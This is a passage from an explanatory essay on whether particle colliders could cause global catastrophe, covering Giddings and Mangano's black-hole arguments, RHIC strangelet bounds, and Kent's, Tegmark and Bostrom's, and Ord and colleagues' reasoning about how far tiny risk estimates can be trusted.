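In the LHC's head-on collisions the protons' momenta cancel, but the quarks that collide carry unequal shares of the energy, so most of the black holes would still move faster than 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth. A few could be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival is therefore no evidence that uncharged black holes that come to rest inside it would be harmless.

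Dar and colleagues had avoided this difficulty for strangelets by looking at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. That approach does not work for black holes. Giddings and Mangano found that uncharged black holes made in such collisions would leave the galaxy without being caught by gas or stars.

### Why an uncharged black hole is unlikely

Most of these black holes would start out charged, because quarks are charged. Charged particles lose energy steadily as they pass through matter, in a way physicists have measured well. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop those above 100 TeV. Peskin thought they would stop within only tens of metres, because the strong force that binds nuclei would also act on them. Either way, if cosmic rays could make these black holes, billions of them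 would have collected in the Earth and the Sun, and neither has been destroyed.

A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating. Black holes are normally expected to lose charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates a particle and an antiparticle, and the black hole absorbs the one with the opposite charge. This process is closely related to Hawking radiation, and nobody had a consistent theory in which black holes neutralize themselves but do not radiate. Giddings and Mangano could point to one difference between the two processes, that the Schwinger mechanism operates outside the black hole's edge while Hawking radiation involves both sides of it. They considered a black hole that neutralizes without radiating a remote possibility, but they did not think existing knowledge strictly ruled it out, so they continued their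 analysis.

### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

If a stable, uncharged black hole settled inside the Earth, it would gain mass at a rate of πr²ρv, where r is the distance within which it can capture matter, ρ is the density of the surroundings and v is its speed through them. At first r would be smaller than an atom, and the black hole would have to pull each nucleus away from the electrical forces holding it in place. Once r exceeded the size of an atom, many atoms could fall in at a time. Giddings and Mangano made assumptions that would speed up the growth. They assumed that the black hole kept moving at 11 kilometres per second during the first stage, that it swallowed every captured nucleus whole, and that solid rock later flowed in freely like a liquid.

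The result depends mostly on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. Inside that distance, extra-dimensional gravity makes a small black hole grow quickly. If the crossover radius is smaller than an atom, the black hole has to grow through the atomic stage under ordinary gravity, which is so weak that this takes hundreds of billions of years. By the end of that stage it would weigh about 100,000 tonnes, and its growth would still release no more than about 300 kilowatts.

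More extra dimensions mean a smaller crossover radius. The table gives Giddings and Mangano's results, counting time as a dimension, so the familiar world has four. They assumed the fastest possible growth for the Earth and the slowest for the stars.

| Total dimensions | Time to consume the Earth, at least | Time to consume a dense star, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with the largest crossover radius experiments then allowed | Hundreds of thousands of years | Years, in a white dwarf |
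| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Hundreds to a few thousand years, in a white dwarf |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years, in a white dwarf |
| 8 to 11 | Over 100 billion years | About 10 million years, in a neutron star |

The Sun has about five billion years left, so with seven or more dimensions it would destroy the Earth before a black hole could. Five dimensions are also safe if the extra one is curved strongly enough to keep the crossover radius below about 200 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the radius of an atom.) Larger radii needed new evidence, because Giddings and Mangano could not show that the Earth would outlast a trapped black hole. They called the shortest times "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

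### White dwarfs as a natural experiment

They found that evidence in white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. If a cosmic ray makes a black hole at the surface of a white dwarf, the star may be dense enough to stop the black hole even if it has no charge. The black hole would then grow about 19,000 times faster than in the Earth. At a crossover radius of 200 ångströms, it would destroy the star within a few hundred thousand years. Astronomers can tell a white dwarf's age from how far it has cooled, and some are more than a billion years old.

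Not every white dwarf will do. It has to be heavy enough to stop the black holes. A star with the Sun's mass can stop all those the LHC could make with five or six dimensions. With seven dimensions, stopping the heaviest takes a star at least about 1.1 times as massive as the Sun, although black holes that heavy would need more than 20 billion years to consume the Earth anyway. The star also needs a weak magnetic field, because a strong one makes cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they arrive. Giddings and Mangano set the limit at a few hundred thousand gauss. (The Earth's field is about half a gauss.)

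They named eight white dwarfs that met these conditions, with masses from 0.97 to 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Even the youngest were old enough for the argument, because the dangerous black holes would destroy a white dwarf in much less than 100 million years. This matters because only four of the eight were at least a billion years old, and of those four, two were slightly lighter than the Sun and astronomers disagreed about the mass of a third. The argument also doesn't need many black holes, and thousands would have collected in a suitable star within ten million years even if all cosmic rays were iron.

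White dwarfs rule out stable black holes for any crossover radius above about 15 ångströms. If the crossover radius is below 200 ångströms, a black hole would grow too slowly in the Earth to matter. Both arguments therefore apply between 15 and 200 ångströms, so neither needs to be exact at its limit.

Neutron stars provide a further check because they are even denser than white dwarfs and would stop any of these black holes almost at once. However, their magnetic fields keep most energetic cosmic rays away. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would make black holes there, and the uncharged ones would fly on into the neutron star, unaffected by its field. This check is weaker than the one from white dwarfs because it depends on a reasonable share of cosmic rays being protons. The alternative was to rely on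 very energetic neutrinos from space, which nobody had yet detected in 2008.

### The LSAG report and its endorsement

The LSAG report, by Ellis and colleagues, adopted these results and summarized them without the mathematics. Mangano was one of its five authors, which matters to the question of who checked the reviewers. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the attempt to stop the LHC in court, points out that CERN's rationale had changed. In 2003 CERN argued that any black holes would be safe because they would decay, while in 2008 it relied on the cosmic-ray argument as Giddings and Mangano had developed it. CERN still used the decay argument in 2008, but its safety case no longer depended on that argument alone.

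The article also points out a difference in wording. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which leaves room for a negligible risk. Ellis and colleagues wrote that the black holes "present no conceivable danger". That goes too far, since Giddings and Mangano had just written a long paper ruling out a conceivable danger.

The president of CERN's governing Council asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion on both documents. Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza and three colleagues, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, gave that opinion in *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, and the full committee endorsed it. On its public page, CERN describes the LSAG report as "reviewed and endorsed" by the committee, which it calls a group of external scientists.

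Ellis and colleagues also dealt briefly with vacuum decay and magnetic monopoles. For vacuum decay, they used the number of natural collisions. Monopoles are hypothetical particles that carry a single magnetic pole, and some theories allow them to break up protons. The 2003 study had calculated that a monopole made at the LHC would destroy only about a microgram of matter before it left the Earth. Monopoles also interact with matter much more strongly than electric charges do, so the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays made. The simple cosmic-ray argument therefore works for them.

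### What RHIC had taught physicists about strangelets

The LHC also collides lead nuclei, and observations alone gave only a weak bound on strangelets from these collisions. Dar and colleagues calculated in 1999 that their supernova argument would give the LHC a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller than RHIC's, because cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC are much rarer. Their bound for RHIC was one in 50 million, so the bound for a similar number of collisions at the LHC would be about one in 1,000. They recommended either improving the limit or relying more on theory. If iron collisions make strangelets as readily as lead collisions, the bound becomes about a hundred billion times stronger.

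By 2008 physicists had years of measurements from RHIC, and Ellis and colleagues used them to argue that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. The particles from RHIC's collisions, even rare ones containing three strange quarks, appeared in the proportions expected from matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would melt at a small fraction of that temperature. It also needs a surplus of quarks over antiquarks, and the density of that surplus falls as the collision energy rises. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot as RHIC's, with a less dense surplus of quarks.

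The measurements also counted against the theory that a slowly cooling soup of quarks might leave strangelets behind. The soup at RHIC expanded at about half the speed of light and fell apart within 10<sup>-23</sup> seconds. Particles with strange quarks and those with strange antiquarks showed no sign of the separation that the theory required.

RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the furnace model described the results as well as it did for gold. Kent had questioned the Brookhaven reviewers' assumption that iron collisions on the Moon can stand in for gold collisions in the laboratory. The copper results support that assumption, but only indirectly, since the experiments compared ordinary particles and nobody has seen a strangelet. Ellis and colleagues admitted that there was no rigorous proof that a stable strangelet must have a positive charge. They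 also proposed using the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, which would be enough for an initial test of whether the furnace model still held.

### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) described a black hole that could harm the Earth without destroying white dwarfs. Plaga used a model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes emit Hawking radiation, but so weakly at first that they can survive and grow. The radiation becomes stronger as they gain mass.

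In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. Its radiation then pushes matter away as hard as gravity pulls it in, so it stops growing and turns everything it swallows into radiation. Its power is 5×10<sup>16</sup> watts, equal to a 12-megaton bomb every second, or 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth. Near the surface it would destroy CERN and its surroundings, and deeper down it would eventually overheat the planet. But the same black hole in a white dwarf would give off less than a millionth of the Sun's light, too little for astronomers to notice, and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. The survival of white dwarfs would therefore not show that such black holes are harmless to the Earth.

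Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied the same month, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, that Plaga's figure for the power was too high by a factor of 10<sup>23</sup>. In the standard theory, the power of Hawking radiation depends on the black hole's radius, and the radius Plaga had chosen gives about a tenth of a microwatt. They said he had used a formula that calculates the power from the mass and holds only for black holes in ordinary four-dimensional gravity. A four-dimensional black hole with the same mass would be vastly smaller and therefore much hotter, so the formula gave far stronger radiation than the standard theory predicts, although Plaga had meant to describe unusually weak radiation.

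Plaga replied in a revised version of his paper that his critics were objecting to something he had not done. He had taken the power from Casadio and Harms's formula and used the four-dimensional formula only to fix its value at one mass. This does not fully answer the criticism. Fixing the value at that mass also sets the scale of the power at every smaller mass, and at that mass Plaga's black hole is still hundreds of trillions of times wider than the four-dimensional formula assumes. He could fairly say that Casadio and Harms had done the same in a published paper, but then their model has the same problem.

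Casadio and Harms themselves, with a colleague, argued against catastrophic growth in 2009. According to Plaga, their result assumed that the extra dimension was curved on a scale of about a micrometre, when experiments still allowed up to 44 micrometres. He calculated that any scale above about 15 micrometres would let the black hole live long enough to grow out of control. If he described their paper correctly, they had shown that a range of cases was safe, but not why the others could be ignored.

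Giddings and Mangano's short reply did not address Plaga's second objection. They had considered only black holes with at least three times the Planck mass, because the theory of black holes is unreliable below that. Lighter ones might still form, and might interact so weakly that they pass through white dwarfs. With two extra dimensions, the argument would fail if the heaviest black holes interacted ten times less than expected. This is a real limit on what Giddings and Mangano had shown, but it removes only one part of the safety argument. To be dangerous, such a black hole would still have to be stable, lose its charge and exist in a universe with extra dimensions of the right size.

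Plaga proposed that CERN raise the energy in steps of about a factor of two, analyse more than the planned one in ten million collisions, and program the detectors to stop the machine if they detected dangerous black holes. CERN had planned to start at more than five times the energy of any earlier collider, but technical problems forced it to begin at about three and a half times.

### What uneventful running adds

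The LHC has since run for many years at energies close to its design value, and its experiments have reported no microscopic black holes. This makes it less likely that gravity becomes strong at these energies, which is the first condition for every black-hole scenario. But physicists look mainly for the burst of particles that an evaporating black hole would produce. A stable, uncharged black hole would leave the detector without a burst, so the searches are weaker evidence against the kind that people feared.

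The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of the LHC's safety than it seems. On Giddings and Mangano's most pessimistic assumptions, a black hole would need tens of thousands of years to consume the planet, so nobody would expect to notice it after two decades. Years of running without incident are good evidence against Plaga's scenario, however, because for the values he chose, the disaster would begin within milliseconds.

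Even for a fast disaster, a record of running without harm gives only a weak bound on future risk. If a machine has made N collisions without harm, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the chance of disaster per collision is about 3/N. If the chance were that high, another N collisions would probably cause a disaster, so one harmless programme cannot show that a second would be safe. The white dwarfs provide a far stronger bound because they have undergone far more collisions, over millions of years. RHIC's years of running still helped the LHC, because physicists measured what came out of the collisions and used it to test the theory behind the safety case.

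Each new machine also needs its own comparison with natural collisions. Peskin warned that cosmic rays become rare so quickly at higher energies that physicists have little experience of collisions above 100 TeV. He thought they would have to persuade the public to trust more of the theory for colliders beyond that energy.

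## How far could the small numbers be trusted?

The collider reviews contain some very small probabilities. Dar and colleagues, for instance, put the chance of a strangelet disaster during RHIC's planned ten years at no more than one in 50 million. Some critics thought even this risk was too high for a disaster that would kill everyone. Others doubted that anyone could know a probability that small, because the reasoning behind it might be wrong.

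### Expected deaths

In 2003 Kent converted the strangelet bounds into expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The world then had about six billion people, so a bound of one in 50 million (2×10<sup>-8</sup>) allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious lunar bound that the Brookhaven reviewers could still calculate, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Expected deaths stay below one only if the bound is lower than about 1.6×10<sup>-10</sup>. Only the reviewers' strongest lunar bound, 2×10<sup>-11</sup>, is that low, and it allows up to about 0.12 expected deaths.

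These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Kent asked whether these limits would reassure people who did not want to rely on the theory.

One objection is that people routinely accept a risk of one in 50 million, which is roughly an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors and the leader of CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

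Kent answered with two standard principles of risk analysis. The first is that rational people are normally averse to risk, so they regard a gamble as at least as bad as its average outcome. The second is that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Together, these imply that a 2×10<sup>-8</sup> chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent guessed that most people would tolerate no more than about ten certain deaths for the sake of RHIC, and he was sure that no government would have approved a machine it knew would kill 120 people.

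Applying these principles to deaths is a moral judgement as well as a calculation, but the comparison with sharks does not refute it. Hardly anybody would call a machine safe if it were certain to kill 120 people picked at random from the whole world, yet each person's chance of dying would also be one in 50 million.

### A limit taken from radiation policy

As far as Kent could tell, nobody had seriously examined how unlikely a global catastrophe must be before an experiment is allowed to go ahead. So he looked at what regulators already required for smaller dangers, and chose the British rules for disposing of solid nuclear waste.

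Under those rules, the yearly risk of serious harm to health from a disposal site must be below one in 100,000, and the operator must keep looking for ways to reduce it until it is below one in a million. The rules protect the people most exposed to the site, usually a few to a few hundred, and a typical accident would kill fewer than ten of them. Kent summarized the policy as forbidding more than a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five, so if the acceptable probability falls in proportion, the limit for killing everyone is 10<sup>-15</sup> a year. Kent thought an acceptable risk should be well below even this, because of risk aversion.

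All the strangelet bounds are far above the limit. The supernova bound, spread over ten years, is 2×10<sup>-9</sup> a year, about two million times the limit. The strongest lunar bound is 2,000 times the limit. But the reviewers' bound on vacuum decay from gold collisions, 2×10<sup>-27</sup> a year, is far below it.

Kent also calculated a stricter limit that counts future generations. If ten billion people live on Earth at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity would otherwise last another billion years, then destroying the planet prevents about 10<sup>17</sup> lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10<sup>-22</sup> a year. The British rules already gave future people at least as much protection as people alive now. But they protected people who will exist, and Kent admitted that it is hard to say who is harmed if future people never exist. He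 suggested asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. The stricter limit will not persuade anyone who answers no.

The choice of policy is the weakest part of this derivation. Rules for nuclear waste are strict, and applying the same scaling to a more lenient policy would give a looser limit. But the limit would have to be about two million times looser for the supernova bound to satisfy it.

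### Do larger natural risks make the limit pointless?

Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered a much more lenient standard, which Kent calls the "asteroid test". An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and could plausibly wipe out humanity. Allowing for some doubt about whether it would, the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-8</sup> a year. The argument is that if we live with that risk, there is no point in demanding that a collider be a million times safer. Under this test, an artificial risk would be acceptable if it were below about 10<sup>-9</sup> a year or, in a stricter version, far below that.

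The supernova bound narrowly fails this test too, at 2×10<sup>-9</sup> a year, though the strongest lunar bound passes.

Kent did not see why one risk should justify adding another that is easy to avoid. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by saying that these were a small share of all deaths. Nor is the risk from asteroids wholly unavoidable, since people were already considering how to defend against them. Kent acknowledged that many thoughtful people found the asteroid test reasonable, but he thought there was too little agreement on it to justify risking everyone's life.

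The asteroid comparison is more useful for deciding how to spend money. A government might well save more expected lives by tracking asteroids than by paying for a tighter bound on the risk from strangelets. But that doesn't make the collider's risk acceptable, because postponing a collider doesn't stop anybody from tracking asteroids.

Kent gave more weight to the objection that he had counted the risks of RHIC and ignored its benefits. Physics sometimes leads to discoveries that save many lives, and the chance that RHIC would contribute to one need not be small compared with 10<sup>-15</sup>. He accepted that this could justify running the machine at a higher risk than his limit allows. But the laboratories had claimed that the risk was negligible, and the benefits could show only that it was worth taking. Kent also thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious experimental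 programme before the full run, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds a great deal.

### What the Brookhaven reviewers withdrew

In the October 1999 first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues had made much stronger claims for the bounds. They considered lunar collisions at RHIC's full energy, and lunar collisions involving gold at lower energy, and wrote that either case "still leaves a comfortable margin of error". Their figures at the time implied bounds of about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth. They also described the supernova result as a factor of 10<sup>8</sup> below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value was the probability per collision at which RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, so a machine with a one in ten chance of destroying the planet would count as safe.

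In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed how four good physicists had made this mistake. If RHIC were likely to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the reviewers' figures about 10,000 of them should have come to rest on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e<sup>-10,000</sup>, which is practically zero. The Moon is still there, which rules out a likely disaster at RHIC and can seem to settle the question. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC is one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon falls to one and the Moon's chance of surviving rises to 37 percent, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

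The reviewers removed these statements after Kent criticized them. In the revised version, they write that they "do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". They also recalculated the lunar bounds, which became ten times stronger, and said that the theoretical arguments were sufficient on their own.

Kent called this position possibly defensible but "not the case that was originally made and publicised". His criticism is only partly fair, because the first version already said that theory alone excluded any danger. But it also said that cosmic rays provided "ample reassurance", and Brookhaven's public statements relied heavily on that claim. According to Kent, the American government authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in April 2003. He deliberately left open whether theory alone was reassuring enough.

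### Survivors always find that they survived

Kent accepted that the survival of the Moon and the stars was evidence, and asked how strong it was. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom questioned whether the Earth's own survival is evidence at all.

Suppose the firm in the earlier glass jar example has sent inspectors to many warehouses, and a bursting jar would kill the inspector. Every surviving inspector will report that no jar burst, however dangerous the jars are. These reports are no evidence of safety unless the firm also knows how many inspectors it sent.

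People who study the Earth's history are in the same position as the inspectors. Whatever the rate of planetary catastrophes, anybody who looks back will find that their own planet has survived so far. *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), the short version of the paper published in *Nature*, says that the Earth's survival does not rule out a rate as high as one catastrophe every 1,000 years in a typical part of the universe. At that rate, nearly every planet would be destroyed long before anybody evolved on it, but in a large enough universe a few would survive by luck, and all the observers would live on those.

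This problem is most serious for vacuum decay, because Hut and Rees reasoned from the fact that we are still here. It matters much less when the evidence is an object whose destruction we could have survived and noticed. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter. That evidence could still be biased if one planet's collapse threw out particles that destroyed its neighbours, since we could then only live in a solar system where this hadn't happened. But astronomers have also watched planets pass in front of other stars and dim their light, so those planets have not collapsed. Many stars have survived for more than ten billion years, even though a star would capture such particles more easily than a planet would. The white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano used for the LHC are also good evidence, because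 we could have survived and noticed their destruction.

### Using the date of the Earth's formation

We can't estimate the risk of vacuum decay by observing distant objects, because it spreads at the speed of light and we would see another star's destruction only at the moment of our own. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed.

Suppose that vacuum decay reaches any region of space once in a billion years on average. The chance that a region survives for t billion years is then e<sup>-t</sup>. A region is about 55 times as likely to survive for the first 5.1 billion years after the Big Bang as for the first 9.1 billion. If decay were this frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would last long enough to produce late ones. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late.

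To make this precise, Tegmark and Bostrom took a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date and multiplied it by the chance that a region would survive until then. A planet must also survive until observers evolve, but this requirement lowers the chances of early and late planets by the same factor. It therefore doesn't affect the comparison, however long observers take to evolve. They ruled out an average interval between catastrophes shorter than 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, and one shorter than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 percent confidence.

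They then applied this limit of about one catastrophe per billion years to colliders. The Brookhaven review suggested that natural collisions would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. The yearly risk from accelerators is therefore at most 10<sup>-12</sup>, which they called "reassuringly small".

The result for vacuum decay alone is much better than this, because natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by far more than 1,000 to one. The original argument in effect assumed that no decay had occurred in the 14 billion years since the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument allows one decay per billion years, so it weakens the original bound only by a factor of about 14. For gold collisions, the bound on the risk over RHIC's lifetime rises from 2×10<sup>-26</sup> to about 3×10<sup>-25</sup>, which makes no practical difference.

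### Doubts about the repair

On December 16, 2005, Kent posted an objection titled *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005). An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, and a strangelet that arrives before a solar system forms is unlikely to still be there when it does. If catastrophes strike only after planets form, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers. In that case, we cannot use the Earth's formation date to infer how often catastrophes happen.

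Kent withdrew the comment two days later. In a revised paper dated the same day, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes and use the date argument only for vacuum decay. His objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it already contained planets.

He had also made two smaller complaints that the revision does not address. The first was that, under the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions about strangelets, natural disasters would be only about ten times as frequent as accelerator disasters, not 1,000 times. The second was that a yearly risk of 10<sup>-12</sup> is still 1,000 times the limit he had derived from radiation policy.

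A more basic doubt is how to reason from our own existence. Tegmark and Bostrom treat us as typical members of whatever group of observers exists. Someone could instead treat our existence itself as evidence. A universe with frequent catastrophes contains few observers, so our existence would be evidence against such a universe, and the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety after all. Neither rule is obviously correct. The choice hardly matters for vacuum decay, since one rule leaves the original bound unchanged and the other weakens it by a factor of about 14. It matters more for dangers with less evidence from elsewhere, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the correction to natural extinction risks in general.

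### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, took this episode as evidence that a safety argument can look complete to experts and still be missing something. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and repaired the flaw. Their repair depends on a complicated model of planet formation and on disputed reasoning about observers, and either might be wrong. Ord and colleagues somewhat exaggerate the flaw, which mainly affected vacuum decay and barely changed the bound there, but they were right about the wider lesson.

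They wanted to know what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader also has to consider argument failure, the possibility that the argument is unsound because its theory, model or calculation is wrong. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

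P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. The first is weighted by the probability that the argument is sound, and the second by the probability that it is flawed.

Ord and colleagues suppose that the report has only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The possibility that the report is sound contributes 10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999, or about one in a billion, to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup>, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the risk given in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

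The same reasoning applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible. In that case P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) is not.

The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. The table uses the same two figures, both one in 1,000, for reports with different conclusions.

| Risk in the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 10 percent |
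| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | Twofold |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | A thousandfold |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | A millionfold |

A doctor who puts the risk of an operation at one in 1,000 can ignore an extra one-in-a-million risk from a flawed argument. A physicist who claims a risk of one in a trillion can't, and refining the calculation to one in a quadrillion wouldn't help, because the corrected risk would still be one in a million. The stakes also matter, because an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire isn't worth worrying about, but the same chance of a billion deaths is.

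When a reported risk is close to zero, it has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any mistake that changes the number will raise it. If the reported risk is moderate, doubt about the argument could just as easily lower it as raise it.

### How often are arguments flawed?

To judge whether one in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientists make mistakes elsewhere. About six in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database are retracted. One statistical model suggests the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about one or two percent of the time, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that physicists may well be more careful, but many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.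 Dar and colleagues' supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 percent, far higher than the risk the argument was supposed to bound.

Mistakes can arise in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The Los Alamos designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but an incomplete model. They neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

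The collider literature also contains errors, including an apparent miscalculation about black holes by the Brookhaven reviewers. Kent's published paper mistakenly doubled the reviewers' weakest lunar bound, and he corrected this in 2015 after a reader questioned it. In the correction, he multiplied a risk of one in 100,000 by 0.37 and got one in 36,788 instead of about one in 272,000. Careful people made these mistakes while writing about safety, so one in 1,000 looks like a low estimate of the chance that a long argument contains a mistake.

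None of those mistakes made a disaster more likely, though. A flawed argument often has a true conclusion, so the formula includes P(X|not A), and its result is useful only if the value used for that term is reasonable.

### The LHC as an illustration

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC by working backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths, using 1,000 as an illustration. The world had 6.5 billion people in 2008, so the total probability of disaster could be at most 1.5×10<sup>-7</sup>. They then assumed that the LHC's safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which they considered generous. To stay within the limit, the chance of a disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

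I think 0.15 percent is less bold than Ord and colleagues suggest. If a safety report proved worthless, we would be back where we were before anybody wrote it. For black holes at the LHC, a disaster would have required extra dimensions of a suitable size, black holes that do not evaporate, and some way for them to lose their charge. Many physicists would have put the chance of all that well below 0.15 percent without reading the report. But that opinion rests on the same physics as the report, so it could share the same flaw, and Ord and colleagues are right that nobody has a reliable way to put a number on it.

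The illustration also allows far more deaths than Kent would. If the limit is one expected death instead of 1,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.00015 percent, which is much harder to be confident of.

### Why several arguments help

No argument can rule out the possibility that it is flawed, but adding another can reduce the chance that all of them are. If two arguments are independent and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when every argument is flawed, adding the second argument lowers the risk from argument failure from one in a million to one in a billion.

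Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for basing their case against danger from black holes at the LHC on successive arguments from decay, electric charge and the survival of dense stars. Each argument covers cases in which the previous ones fail.

How much this helps depends on how independent the arguments are. One misunderstanding could undermine both of the first two, because losing charge and evaporating are closely related. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, but a flaw in the first raised the chance of a flaw in the second to one in ten, both would fail one time in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if they were independent. The white dwarf evidence adds more, because it assumes that the black holes neither decay nor stay charged. For RHIC, Kent warned against simply adding the observational evidence to the theory, because the strangelet bounds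 themselves depend on theoretical assumptions.

In 2000 Kent had already made a related point about those bounds, that nobody can be more confident of a bound than of the assumptions behind it. In ordinary research, he wrote, scientists can safely ignore an idea with a one percent chance of being right, but when everyone's life is at stake, even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high". Together with Ord and colleagues' formula, this point makes his limit of 10<sup>-15</sup> a year extremely hard to meet. It would take four fully independent arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and then only a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if all four failed.

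Kent recommended that one team make the case for safety while another tries to find flaws in it, and Ord and colleagues recommended the same. They also wanted other people to repeat the calculations independently, which they considered the most effective way to remove mistakes.

### Would this forbid dropping a pencil?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If every argument for safety might be flawed, and everyone's lives are at stake, it may seem that we should never drop a pencil.

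Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so it is just as likely that *not* dropping it would. The two tiny risks cancel out, leaving no reason to prefer either choice. The formula is meant for cases where there is some reason to think acting is more dangerous than not acting. The collider critics had such a reason, because physicists had described ways a collision might go wrong and taken them seriously enough to publish calculations.

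This reply is sound, but it also weakens the case against the colliders. The decision depends on how much running the machine adds to the risk, and also on what might be lost by not running it, such as the discoveries Kent mentioned. A merely imagined mechanism adds very little risk. The critics therefore still have to say how plausible the feared mechanism would be if the safety argument failed, because the formula does not supply that estimate.

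Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a reported risk of one in a billion at face value. If there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is instead one in a million, the overall risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

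## What did Posner conclude about RHIC?

Richard Posner was a judge on the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit who also taught law at the University of Chicago and was known for applying economics to legal questions. In his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he examined four dangers that he thought governments neglected: asteroids, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and strangelets from particle colliders. While Kent asked how small a collider's risk would have to be to be acceptable, Posner asked whether RHIC was still worth its price if the risk counted as one of its costs.

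Posner was not worried about vacuum decay. He reasoned that if there is intelligent life elsewhere, some civilization has probably already built a machine as powerful as RHIC, yet the universe is still here. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors, published a year later, undermines this argument.

### The calculation

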